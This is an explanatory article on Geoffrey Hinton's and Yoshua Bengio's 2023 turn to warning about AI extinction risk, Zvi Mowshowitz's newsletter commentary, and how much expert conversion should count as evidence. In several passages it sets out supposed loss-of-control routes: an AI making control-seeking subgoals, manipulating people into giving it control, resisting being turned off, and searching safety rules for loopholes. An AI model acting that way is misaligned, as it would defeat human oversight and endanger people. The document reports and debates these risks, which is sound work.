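# Zvi Mowshowitz on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's turn to warning about AI

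## What did Hinton and Bengio change their minds about, and who is Zvi Mowshowitz?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research made modern artificial intelligence possible. In the spring of 2023, both began to warn publicly that AI systems could soon become more intelligent than people and escape human control. Neither had treated this danger as pressing before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, covered their change of view as it happened and has followed their statements and proposals since.

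Both scientists made their names with neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, in rough imitation of brain cells. A network learns from examples by adjusting those strengths, instead of following rules that someone has written out. When Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, most of the field thought it was a dead end. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile of Hinton, Bengio and their colleague Yann LeCun. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the network to find how each connection should change to reduce it. Bengio found a way to represent words as patterns of activity in a network. His later work on a technique called attention contributed to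 the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it.

Neural networks gained general acceptance in 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their small company the next year for $44 million. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for helping to make deep learning (neural networks with many layers) central to the field. Hinton later won a Nobel Prize as well. At the time of the Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio worried publicly about what people would do with the technology. Hinton spoke of autonomous weapons, and Bengio had helped write a declaration on responsible AI. Bengio thought human-level AI "might take a very long time".

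### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after a decade there. He had changed his mind, first of all, about when machines would become smarter than people. He had believed this was 30 to 50 years off, or further. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he told the newspaper. In March he had already told CBS that he expected general-purpose AI in 20 years or less, though until recently he had estimated 20 to 50, according to Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*. His language was stronger by May, when Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, quoted him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views and that AI systems were very close to being more intelligent than people.

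Hinton had long thought computer models weaker than the brain. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data, he began to suspect that the models were better in some respects. Part of his argument rests on the number of connections. The brain has about 100 trillion, while the technology under ChatGPT had, by his figure, between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any single person. Hinton reasoned that if so much knowledge fits into so few connections, the computer's method of learning may be better than the brain's.

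That comparison is loose. A connection in a program is far simpler than a connection between brain cells, a store of facts is only one part of intelligence, and Hinton himself said only "maybe" about the point on learning. His other argument is stronger. Many copies of one model can run on different machines, and whatever one copy learns, all the others can have at once, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly and painfully. This argument holds whether or not the brain has the better learning method. Hinton made it at a conference two days after the news broke, in a talk that Brown described in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

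In the same talk he explained how greater intelligence could lead to loss of control. Sooner or later, someone will build systems that set their own subgoals, or intermediate steps towards a larger goal. More control over its surroundings would help such a system with almost any goal, so it would probably make gaining more control a subgoal. It would not need a body to do this, because a model trained on every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate people into acting for it.

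Hinton left Google partly because of his age and partly so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Early coverage had suggested that he left to criticise the company, but he corrected this on Twitter the same day and said Google had acted very responsibly. He also told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. When people asked how he could work on something so potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as saying that you go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet", but he had stopped giving that answer.

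He had no plan to offer in its place. He told The New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Within days, he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and wrote that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). These remarks seem to conflict, but the first probably described what would be wise and the others what he thought companies and governments would do, since he also said at the conference that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it.

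### Bengio's slower path

Bengio had gone public a month before Hinton by signing the *FLI open letter* of March 2023, now usually called the "pause letter". It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed. Bengio had a larger part than most signatories. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists him and Russell among the experts its staff consulted while writing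 the text.

Hinton did not sign. He was still at Google and did not want to criticise companies in public while he worked for one. He also disagreed with the request. Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* that Hinton told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China would not.

Bengio signed while he was still changing his mind. He described the change that August in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Around 2019 he had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but continued his work because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language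 impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought most clearly missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mainly with more computing power and more or better data. He had been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

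Bengio's view of which dangers to fear also changed, but later. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, his April 2023 essay explaining why he signed the letter, he wrote that he probably would not have signed one like it a year earlier. But the dangers he put first were disinformation, the concentration of power, and misuse of the tools by careless or ill-intentioned people. He distanced himself from much of the writing on long-term existential risk, and said that more distant risks are more uncertain.

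A month later, Bengio set out the case for loss of control step by step in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He started from the premise that brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build a machine with human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because its copies could pool their experience and it could read far more than anyone alive. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concluded that someone could build a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, that acts on its own goals. It would be potentially rogue unless those goals firmly included human well-being.

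Bengio described several routes to such a system. Someone who wanted to kill large numbers of people could build one on purpose once the method was public. Well-meaning people could build one by accident, because no one yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. His example is an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population, because its instructions didn't define harm clearly enough. Competition between companies or armies could also favour increasingly autonomous systems, even if nobody wanted that result. Bengio granted in the essay that these scenarios show only what could happen, but he argued that researchers had no method for guaranteeing alignment and that a small misalignment matters more as a system grows more powerful. His argument supports caution but doesn't establish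 how likely these outcomes are.

Hinton commented on a draft of that essay, and in August Bengio adopted Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn. Their technical views still differed, so their alarm did not come from a single shared forecast. Hinton thought researchers probably already had all the ingredients for human-level AI, while Bengio, like LeCun, thought something was missing in reasoning, as he told a US Senate subcommittee that July.

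The August essay is mostly about how hard the change was for Bengio. A BBC headline had reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denied saying. But he did describe how painful it was to suspect that a career he had thought beneficial might have contributed to something very destructive, and how drawn he was to any argument that would dispel the suspicion. He wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. He also warned that biases on either side of the question probably still affected his thinking. Years later, he expressed a more specific regret, telling Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* (2026) that a fully rational person would have seen the risks much earlier, and that he had read the warnings but not taken them seriously.

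### What both men signed, and the dangers they named

On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the same statement for the first time that year. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety organised, says that the whole world should treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. The new statement had even less detail but, as Fortune noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), it also dropped the call for a pause.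 Hinton, who thought a pause hopeless, and Bengio, who had asked for one, could therefore both sign it, but a signature does not show what action the signatory wanted.

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Neither term covers everything Hinton and Bengio were worried about in 2023, and press reports often failed to distinguish these worries.

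Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Hinton said that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to make intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. Bengio (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that a system able to design medicines could also design a biological weapon, and that AI would put such work within reach of many more people. Hinton's most immediate concern was that there would be so much fake text, pictures and video that ordinary people could no longer tell what was true. Bengio feared this too, mainly for its effect on democracy. On jobs, Hinton said that AI takes away drudgery and "might take away more than that". Bengio mentioned the subject only in passing in his essays that year.

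Unlike misuse, loss of control doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Bengio told the Senate that a system might work out that it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and so come into conflict with anyone who tries. He compared setting a goal to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, and a capable party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. People usually fix loopholes after someone has exploited them, which works poorly if the first exploit is a catastrophe.

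Lost jobs and false content could do great damage, but neither would by itself kill everyone. The extinction risk in the Statement on AI Risk must therefore come from loss of control or from the most extreme misuse, such as an engineered pandemic. Hinton made a similar distinction in an interview with Zhao (2025) about his departure. He said misuse was the more urgent problem, but he had wanted to warn that an AI smarter than people might not need them and might take over, which they did not seem to understand.

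### Zvi Mowshowitz

Mowshowitz writes "Don't Worry About the Vase", a free newsletter and blog that usually has about five posts a week. One is a numbered weekly roundup that quotes AI news and comments on it item by item. He says he starts with what language models are useful for, moves to everyday harms and benefits and new products, and then covers catastrophic and existential risk and the public argument about it. He has used this order since almost the start of the series. *AI #2*, from early March 2023, covered short-term developments in sections 2 to 9 and longer-term questions in sections 10 to 20, including the danger to everything of value in the universe. He considers himself a journalist, but he works faster than a newspaper would. He shortens quotations, usually without marking the change, does not fully check every fact, corrects errors after posting, and tells readers to go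 to the original source where it matters. His roundups are therefore good evidence of what he thought about a remark by Hinton or Bengio that week, but weaker evidence of its exact wording.

Mowshowitz thought the risk of extinction was high before either scientist spoke up. In June 2022 he published a very long response to AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. On 1 March 2023, four weeks before the pause letter, he published *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* for readers who already shared the fear. He advised them to keep saving for retirement, pursuing careers and having children, and to avoid large debts, because a normal future was still possible and they should be ready for it. In *AI #8*, published in April between Bengio's signature and Hinton's departure, he argued that AI systems would only have to be more powerful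 than people, not vastly more powerful, to take control of the future. He expected this to end badly for humanity, and asked anyone who thought the default was different to explain why.

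## What did Mowshowitz write about their change of view in 2023?

Mowshowitz first commented on Hinton's departure in his weekly roundup of early May 2023, a few days after the news, and treated it as the week's main event in the public argument about AI. Mowshowitz's summary emphasized the existential dangers among those Hinton wanted to talk about. Hinton now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most mental work about as well as a person) within 5 to 20 years, and had no idea how this could plausibly go well.

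Mowshowitz expected little from government at this point. In the same introduction he mentioned that Vice President Kamala Harris was meeting the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about AI safety, and added sarcastically that policy would surely get off to a great start.

### Hinton's lecture and "comparable effort"

Four weeks later Mowshowitz wrote about Hinton at more length in *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*. Hinton had given a lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge summarised on Twitter. Mowshowitz wrote that "Hinton continues to be pure fire" and passed on much of the summary without comment. Hinton had said, for example, that if superintelligence might be five years away, the problem couldn't be left to philosophers and needed people with practical experience. When an audience member asked about open-source AI (models that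 anyone may download and alter), Hinton asked how they felt about open-source nuclear weapons.

Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn was new to Mowshowitz. The day before, he had published a long list of the questions on which people's estimates of AI risk depend, and the argument was not on it. Mowshowitz explained that his list dealt with the consequences of AGI, not with when or whether it would arrive, and also that the argument hadn't occurred to him. So his own fear of extinction did not rest on the argument that had done most to change Hinton's mind.

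Most of his commentary was about Hinton's advice that the people building superintelligence put a "comparable" amount of effort into keeping such systems under control as into improving them. Mowshowitz expected many readers to find this completely unreasonable. He defended it by comparing it to aligning other people, the one alignment problem that people already have experience with. He argued that every company and every society spends a large share of its time and money keeping its members working towards common ends, and that much of raising a child is the same kind of work. Attempts to run whole societies with less of this effort, or by other methods, went badly (he alluded to communism). A small group whose members all work at full strength towards one goal, without constant struggle to hold it together, is so unusual that he compared it to having superpowers. He thought that, counting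 missed opportunities, people sacrifice the vast majority of what they could produce to this problem.

Mowshowitz then turned to GPT-4. OpenAI had held it back for months of safety checks and had given up a good deal of its usefulness to make it behave acceptably. He thought OpenAI could not have sold the product at all if this work had been even moderately less effective, so even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to spend heavily on alignment. He said he had recently come to this view and had not heard many others express it. A week later, in *AI #15*, he wrote that there was "dramatic under-investment in alignment" even by the standard of short-term profit.

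These arguments make a stronger case for a large budget than for what the money would achieve. A company can dismiss a dishonest employee and tighten its rules afterwards, whereas Hinton and Bengio were worried about a failure that nobody could correct. The commercial argument also gives a company a reason to fix only the faults customers notice. Mowshowitz was aware of this gap, and wrote in *AI #15* that he expected most current techniques, if not all, to fail on smarter-than-human systems exactly when people needed them, although the failures might still teach researchers something.

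Mowshowitz wrote only two sentences about Bengio in *AI #14*, in response to the BBC report that Bengio felt "lost". He thought Bengio sounded less clear-headed than Hinton, and that Bengio had mostly realised that things were going horribly wrong. The comparison was probably unfair, since Bengio's May essay on rogue AI is at least as orderly as Hinton's lecture.

### The "very good sentence"

The sentence in the title of *AI #14* is the Statement on AI Risk. Mowshowitz signed it too, though the published list left him out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern, so that each expert would know the others were worried and know that the others knew it too.

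Mowshowitz thought the statement had an immediate effect on public debate. CNN and The New York Times had put extinction at the centre of their coverage, which he called "exactly the right thing". A reporter had raised the question at the White House, and this time no one laughed. "It gives one hope," he wrote. A week later he added that the word "extinction" had clearly strengthened the statement's impact. He began to use "extinction risk" in many places where he had written "existential risk", because he thought most people would understand it more easily.

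Mowshowitz did not separate the effect of Hinton and Bengio from that of the other signatories. He listed them first, but put more weight on how many of the others were running AI companies, including the heads of the three leading laboratories. His posts therefore show what he thought the whole group had achieved, but are much less useful for judging what would have happened if the two scientists had changed their minds and the chief executives had kept quiet.

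Some readers thought the sentence committed its signatories to very little. The economist Garett Jones pointed out that "mitigating" is a careful word, since someone who halves a small risk has mitigated it, and that pandemics and nuclear war cover a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz rejected the second point because the word "extinction" is unambiguous. He accepted the first but considered it a strength, because people can think extinction worth preventing without thinking it likely, and even the lowest plausible estimates were high enough. He added that this was nowhere near "Pascal's Mugging", a philosophical puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify any demand. He also quoted George McGowan's guess that the organisers had chosen the strongest wording that every important signatory would accept. If McGowan was right, the wording was limited to what the least worried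 of those signatories would sign, and Hinton and Bengio may well have been willing to sign something stronger.

### Outsiders and interested parties

Before 2023 a sceptic could say that the people who feared extinction from AI did not build it. The statement made this claim hard to defend, but people kept making it. On 2 June, three days after publication, Lakshya Jain wrote that he generally heard such fears only from people with no experience of engineering AI. Alyssa Vance replied that the list included the leaders of the biggest laboratories, founders of the field and hundreds of academics. Mowshowitz quoted the exchange in *AI #15* to explain why he thought the statement was so good: its signatures disproved a claim that people kept using as a knock-down argument.

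Other critics made nearly the opposite charge, that the warning served the companies that signed it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested that companies might use a far-fetched scenario to draw attention away from harms to workers, privacy and the environment, which would cost them money to address, and to make their products look immensely powerful. He granted that many signatories sincerely believed what they had signed. Mowshowitz found it odd to call people sincere and also describe their statement as a business tactic, and said he would be delighted if companies could guard against extinction without much change to their business. When the pseudonymous writer Beff Jezos claimed that signatories such as Hassabis and Musk all owned large stakes in the leading AI companies and would gain from regulation, Mowshowitz called the claim "blatantly untrue". He also quoted Haydn Belfield, who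 had counted more than 250 university professors on the list and pointed out that they had no products to promote.

Belfield's count is a good answer to the charge against the list as a whole, but it isn't evidence of a particular chief executive's motives. For judging motives, Hinton's resignation matters more than his signature. He told MIT Technology Review that his praise for Google would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. His warnings were also more credible because he no longer drew a salary from a company that might profit from them.

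Mowshowitz never expected the evidence to settle the matter. When one commentator declared that the era of character assassination was over, he answered that it "won't end while humans live". From his experience of Covid, he predicted that latecomers would adopt the position of those who had warned early and still treat them as cranks. *AI #15* contains many examples of such attacks. Mike Solana wrote that only a handful of Bay Area rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's writings, really believed in the danger, and that everyone else who claimed to was lying to seem important. Noah Giansiracusa suggested that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had promoted the fear to repair their reputation after the Sam Bankman-Fried fraud scandal. Mowshowitz replied that AI risk had been the movement's leading cause for many years before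 the scandal.

It was harder to dismiss Solana's question of why people at the laboratories continued if they believed their work might kill everyone. Mowshowitz agreed that others should keep asking them to stop. Daniel Eth had listed explanations, including the belief that AGI was inevitable and better in one's own hands. Mowshowitz added some he called classics: wanting the money, wanting to build up skills for some later good deed, and "someone else would just do it anyway". He was writing about people still at the laboratories, but Hinton had used the last of these about himself. *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* reproduces a passage in which Hinton told The New York Times that he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

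At least one sceptic responded with curiosity. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had argued for making AI go faster because it would help against pandemics, climate change and asteroids. In early June he wrote that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction and asked whom he should talk to. He then talked to Bengio, and the two began to work through concrete threats. Mowshowitz called Bengio "obviously an excellent choice" and accepted that Ng was really trying to understand. This is the clearest example in these posts of Bengio doing something that Mowshowitz, who also offered to talk, probably could not, because Bengio was a colleague of the highest standing in Ng's own field.

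Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, concluded that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate" and that people should now spend less time arguing with sceptics. Mowshowitz agreed that progress had been huge and that any additional effort should go into reducing the danger. But he didn't think people were worried enough yet, and he expected that the argument would never end.

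### From debate to policy

The first sign of an effect on policy came from Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was considering a global AI watchdog in London and planned to propose an international summit on a visit to the United States. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #15* that this was a response to the extinction warning. He also quoted a less flattering account from a government adviser. In that account, officials gave Sunak a list of technologies where Britain might lead in setting standards, and Sunak chose AI over semiconductors and space. Mowshowitz commented that Britain needed to show leadership in something. The two accounts are compatible, since a government already looking for a technology to lead on would find it easier to act on a warning about AI.

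Mowshowitz was less satisfied with the Center for AI Safety's next three proposals, which were legal liability for harm caused by AI, closer regulatory scrutiny of how companies build their models, and human oversight of automated decisions. He noted that these were aimed more at everyday harms than at extinction and left out the measures that seemed most valuable against it. Meanwhile, the policy researcher Yo Shavit was urging people worried about extinction to stop gloating over press attention and form coalitions around measures such as liability, audits and reporting of large training runs. Shavit thought this would give them three-quarters of what they wanted. Mowshowitz asked whether it was three-quarters or almost nothing, judged by how much the measures reduced the chance of everyone dying. He still supported them, saying he would not let the perfect be the enemy of the "net helpful".

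By that test, Bengio's requests to the Senate subcommittee on 25 July were better than the Center's. He asked that organisations developing powerful AI be licensed and required to assess possible harm and allow independent audits, and that systems posing unacceptable risks be restricted. He wanted much more safety research. He also wanted secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to research defences against rogue AI, because no regulation would be perfect. This last request covers the case where someone builds a dangerous system despite the rules, which the Center's three proposals barely addressed.

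In October Hinton and Bengio joined Russell and others in publishing the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a more modest request than Hinton's call in May for comparable effort. They also wanted governments to require developers to register advanced models and report incidents, give outside evaluators access, hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen, and be ready to halt development if a model showed dangerous abilities.

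Mowshowitz gave the paper only a few sentences. He thought it was worth sending to someone who needed the basic case, but told his regular readers they would find nothing new in it. He considered its proposals solid but, as usual, insufficient. He was unsure whether it would persuade anyone, because the enthusiastic reactions he had seen came from people who already agreed.

He said more about an essay that Bengio and Daniel Privitera published in Time that month, which argued that the world could have progress, safety and democracy together. They proposed using existing AI for widely shared goals, a large joint research effort on trustworthy AI, democratic oversight through binding international rules, and monitoring of computing power, along with expert teams to test models for dangers. Mowshowitz thought all four were clearly good ideas, but he doubted that the leaders of a large research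 programme could tell promising alignment work from bad, and he worried about what people might mean by "democratic". He disagreed most with the promise that nobody would have to choose among progress, safety and democracy. He thought people could have some of all three, but only by giving up part of each.

The same October roundup shows that the change in debate had spread unevenly. Mowshowitz read a new opinion poll as evidence that the public broadly understood the danger and was ahead of many safety campaigners. He warned that a majority view can still be unwelcome in polite company, and said people should try not to let that happen with AI. He also reviewed a Google DeepMind paper on how to evaluate the harms of AI systems. Hassabis, who runs the company, had signed the Statement on AI Risk in May, yet the paper had no separate category for existential risk. Mowshowitz thought it should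 have had at least one.

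## How much does a senior researcher's change of mind prove?

A change of mind is evidence for a claim if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. The argument that this applies to Hinton and Bengio rests on three points. They know the technology very well, so they probably did not make a crude mistake about what it can do. People tend to resist unwelcome conclusions, and theirs suggested that their life's work might do enormous harm. Hinton also gave up a senior post at Google to state his conclusion freely.

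Hinton has used the third step himself. Later in 2023 he accused Ng of calling extinction risk "a big-tech conspiracy" and replied that his resignation was a "datapoint that does not fit", Business Insider reported. This is a good answer to a charge of conspiracy, but Hinton could be sincere and still be mistaken about the risk.

The second and third steps are also weaker than they look. Hinton was 75 and left Google partly because of his age. In December 2025 he said that AI might have come "a week or two" later without him, and "So I don't feel that guilty", according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Someone who thinks his work made so little difference has less to lose by calling the result dangerous, although Hinton said in 2023 that part of him regretted his work. Bengio didn't give up a post, but the second step fits him better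 because he described how much he had wanted to find an argument that would excuse him.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and are not Mowshowitz's. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the probability of a leading researcher changing his mind and warning the public is 40% if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. The warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, the reader should multiply the odds by that ratio.

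| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One convert warns the public | 4 | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| A second, fully independent convert does the same | 4 | 16 to 19 | about 46% |
| A third expert stays unconvinced | ½ | 8 to 19 | about 30% |

A second convert who only repeats the first has a ratio of 1 and leaves the reader at 17%. Hinton and Bengio fall between these cases. Bengio signed the pause letter a month before Hinton left Google, so he was not following Hinton's lead. But the same few systems alarmed both men, they read each other's work, and Bengio adopted Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn. If Bengio's warning has a ratio of 2 instead of 4, the two converts bring the reader to about 30%, and one unconvinced colleague would bring the figure back to 17%.

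Selection bias is also a problem. Among thousands of AI researchers, a few would probably come to hold almost any alarming view, and newspapers would report on those few. The Turing Award reduces this problem somewhat, because it singled out three researchers years before two of them, Hinton and Bengio, changed their minds.

Readers can also count the same evidence twice. Hinton told Wired that one of his turning points came when PaLM, a Google language model, explained a joke he had just made up, something he had long told people was far off. Anyone who had already seen a language model explain jokes, and had drawn conclusions from it, had much of Hinton's evidence, so hearing that it impressed him should change their view less.

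### What Mowshowitz says about deference

Deference means believing something because a qualified person believes it, without judging the argument oneself. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz took the signatures on the Statement on AI Risk as proof that people who build AI do fear it. He was correcting a false claim about who was worried, and did not argue that the fear must therefore be justified.

Mowshowitz's most useful post on the subject is *AI #11: In Search of a Moat*, from May 2023. In a section called "Geoffrey Hinton Watch", he wrote of Hinton, "He does not speak often. When he does, it is fire." He then quoted an exchange in which the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos said that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton replied that most people had long thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop something much smarter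 than people from manipulating them into giving it control. Domingos answered that people are already manipulated every day by others less clever than they are and are still all right. Mowshowitz commented that if manipulation is already so easy, people should worry more.

The flat-earth comparison is poor because AI researchers in 2023 knew a good deal about AI. Hinton's question is much better, because you can't answer it by counting researchers. Domingos also gave no figures for the majority he claimed. But Hinton appealed to credentials when it suited him. When the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested asking cognitive scientists about machine intelligence instead of AI researchers, he replied, "I am a cognitive scientist." Mowshowitz reported this exchange without comment.

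In the same post Mowshowitz mocked the economist Tyler Cowen for saying that Hinton's concerns had not meaningfully changed his view. But he was objecting to Cowen's reasoning, which he said assumes that the future will look like the past and that creating things much smarter than humans is only an economics problem. He did not say that Cowen should have deferred to Hinton. In a footnote he admitted that his attempts to write a proper response to such claims kept turning into rants.

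Mowshowitz was most direct about experts when he discussed an essay contest. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was offering more than $200,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk, and a critic complained that no independent specialists would judge them. Mowshowitz answered that the approval of specialists mattered "Not even a tiny bit". The aim was to improve the decisions of the people who allocate the money, so he cared only whether an argument worked on them. His remark was about judging one contest, not expertise in general, but it fits his practice elsewhere in the post. He introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and then disputed his latest proposal on its merits. He also thought the best single point to put to most people was probably the question of why something smarter than us wouldn't become our overlords, which doesn't depend on any expert's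 reputation.

Mowshowitz did endorse the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that people who expect to be more worried about AI in future should be more worried now, calling it "basic Bayes' Rule". A person's present belief should be the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Mowshowitz did not extend this reasoning to experts, but it applies to them too. Anyone who was sure in 2022 that leading researchers would become alarmed once the systems improved had no reason to wait for that to happen before changing their own view.

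### LeCun and Ng

LeCun shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same systems, but he did not change his mind. He had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, so the three men had much the same training. Anyone who counts Hinton's and Bengio's views as evidence has to count LeCun's too, as the worked example does.

How much LeCun's dissent should count depends on what he disagrees about. One of his main reasons is that he doesn't think large language models will lead to human-level AI. He touched on this in 2023 in a conversation that a LessWrong user transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, and he still held the view in 2026, after he had left Meta and founded a company to work on a different approach. The topics listed for Podrocket's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* include why language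 models are not the path to intelligence, why his views diverged from Hinton's and Bengio's, and that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". If LeCun is right about language models, Hinton and Bengio may be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive, but that wouldn't show that people could control one built by another method.

LeCun had a political objection too. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open-source models. That could be true even if the danger is real. LeCun was working at the time for Meta, which was releasing open models, so he had an interest of his own.

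In the table of contents of *AI #143*, from November 2025, Mowshowitz jokes that "Yann LeCun is all set to do Yann LeCun things". The joke makes his attitude to LeCun clear, but it doesn't address LeCun's technical argument.

In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) presented his objection partly as a gap in his own understanding, writing that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He repeated the linguist and computer scientist Chris Manning's claim that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share these fears. He also liked the argument that every new technology, including elevators and cars, sets off a moral panic. But he noted that the current fear had "buy-in from prominent scientists". This weakens the comparison, because the people who feared elevators were generally not the engineers who had made them possible. Ng said he felt an ethical duty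 to keep an open mind, especially because he thought highly of some of the people who disagreed with him.

Ng responded sensibly to Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind. He did not adopt their conclusion, but he took their alarm as a reason to look into the question. If someone can't see how a disaster would happen, that is weak evidence against it until he has looked. Ng's doubt became stronger evidence once he had looked and remained unconvinced. But his dissent and LeCun's are not independent, because the two are old friends who had discussed the pause letter at length. The second dissent should therefore be discounted as much as the second change of mind.

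Mowshowitz welcomed Ng's curiosity in June but disagreed with him that autumn over President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ng thought this would burden small companies as computers improved, and wanted the government to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Mowshowitz accepted that reporting rules can grow into something worse, but argued that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous regardless of its intended use, and that nobody can control how other people apply it once its developer has released it openly.

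### Bengio answers the sceptics

In 2024, after a year of debating LeCun and others, Bengio replied to a longer list of objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He hardly relied on his own standing. He started from the premise that nobody knows how to make a human-level or superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. Because the possible harm is so great, he wanted very strong evidence before anyone concluded that there was nothing to worry about, and he thought the sceptics' arguments fell far short of that.

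Some people told Bengio that AI only predicts the next word and has no true intelligence. He replied that what a system can do matters more than how it does it. Others expected AI to reach human level and stop there. Bengio answered that a system would only need to match the best AI researchers, because its owner could then run hundreds of thousands of copies nonstop and use them to build something better.

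He gave the most attention to the belief that companies will build only well-behaved systems, and he made the loophole argument from his Senate testimony more precise. Suppose a developer gives an AI a main goal and a written description of what counts as unsafe. If the system can easily meet both, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a reading of the safety rules that still allows the goal, and a more capable system will be better at this search.

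Bengio's demand for strong evidence justifies caution, but it doesn't establish how much caution is worthwhile. Almost any new technology would fail a strict enough test. His argument therefore depends on the basic case for danger being plausible, which LeCun and Ng doubted.

### Present harms

Several critics said Hinton was worrying about the wrong thing. The technology writer Paris Marx thought he was distracting people from harms AI was already causing. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out, called it "a privilege" to be able to pass over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography for something further off.

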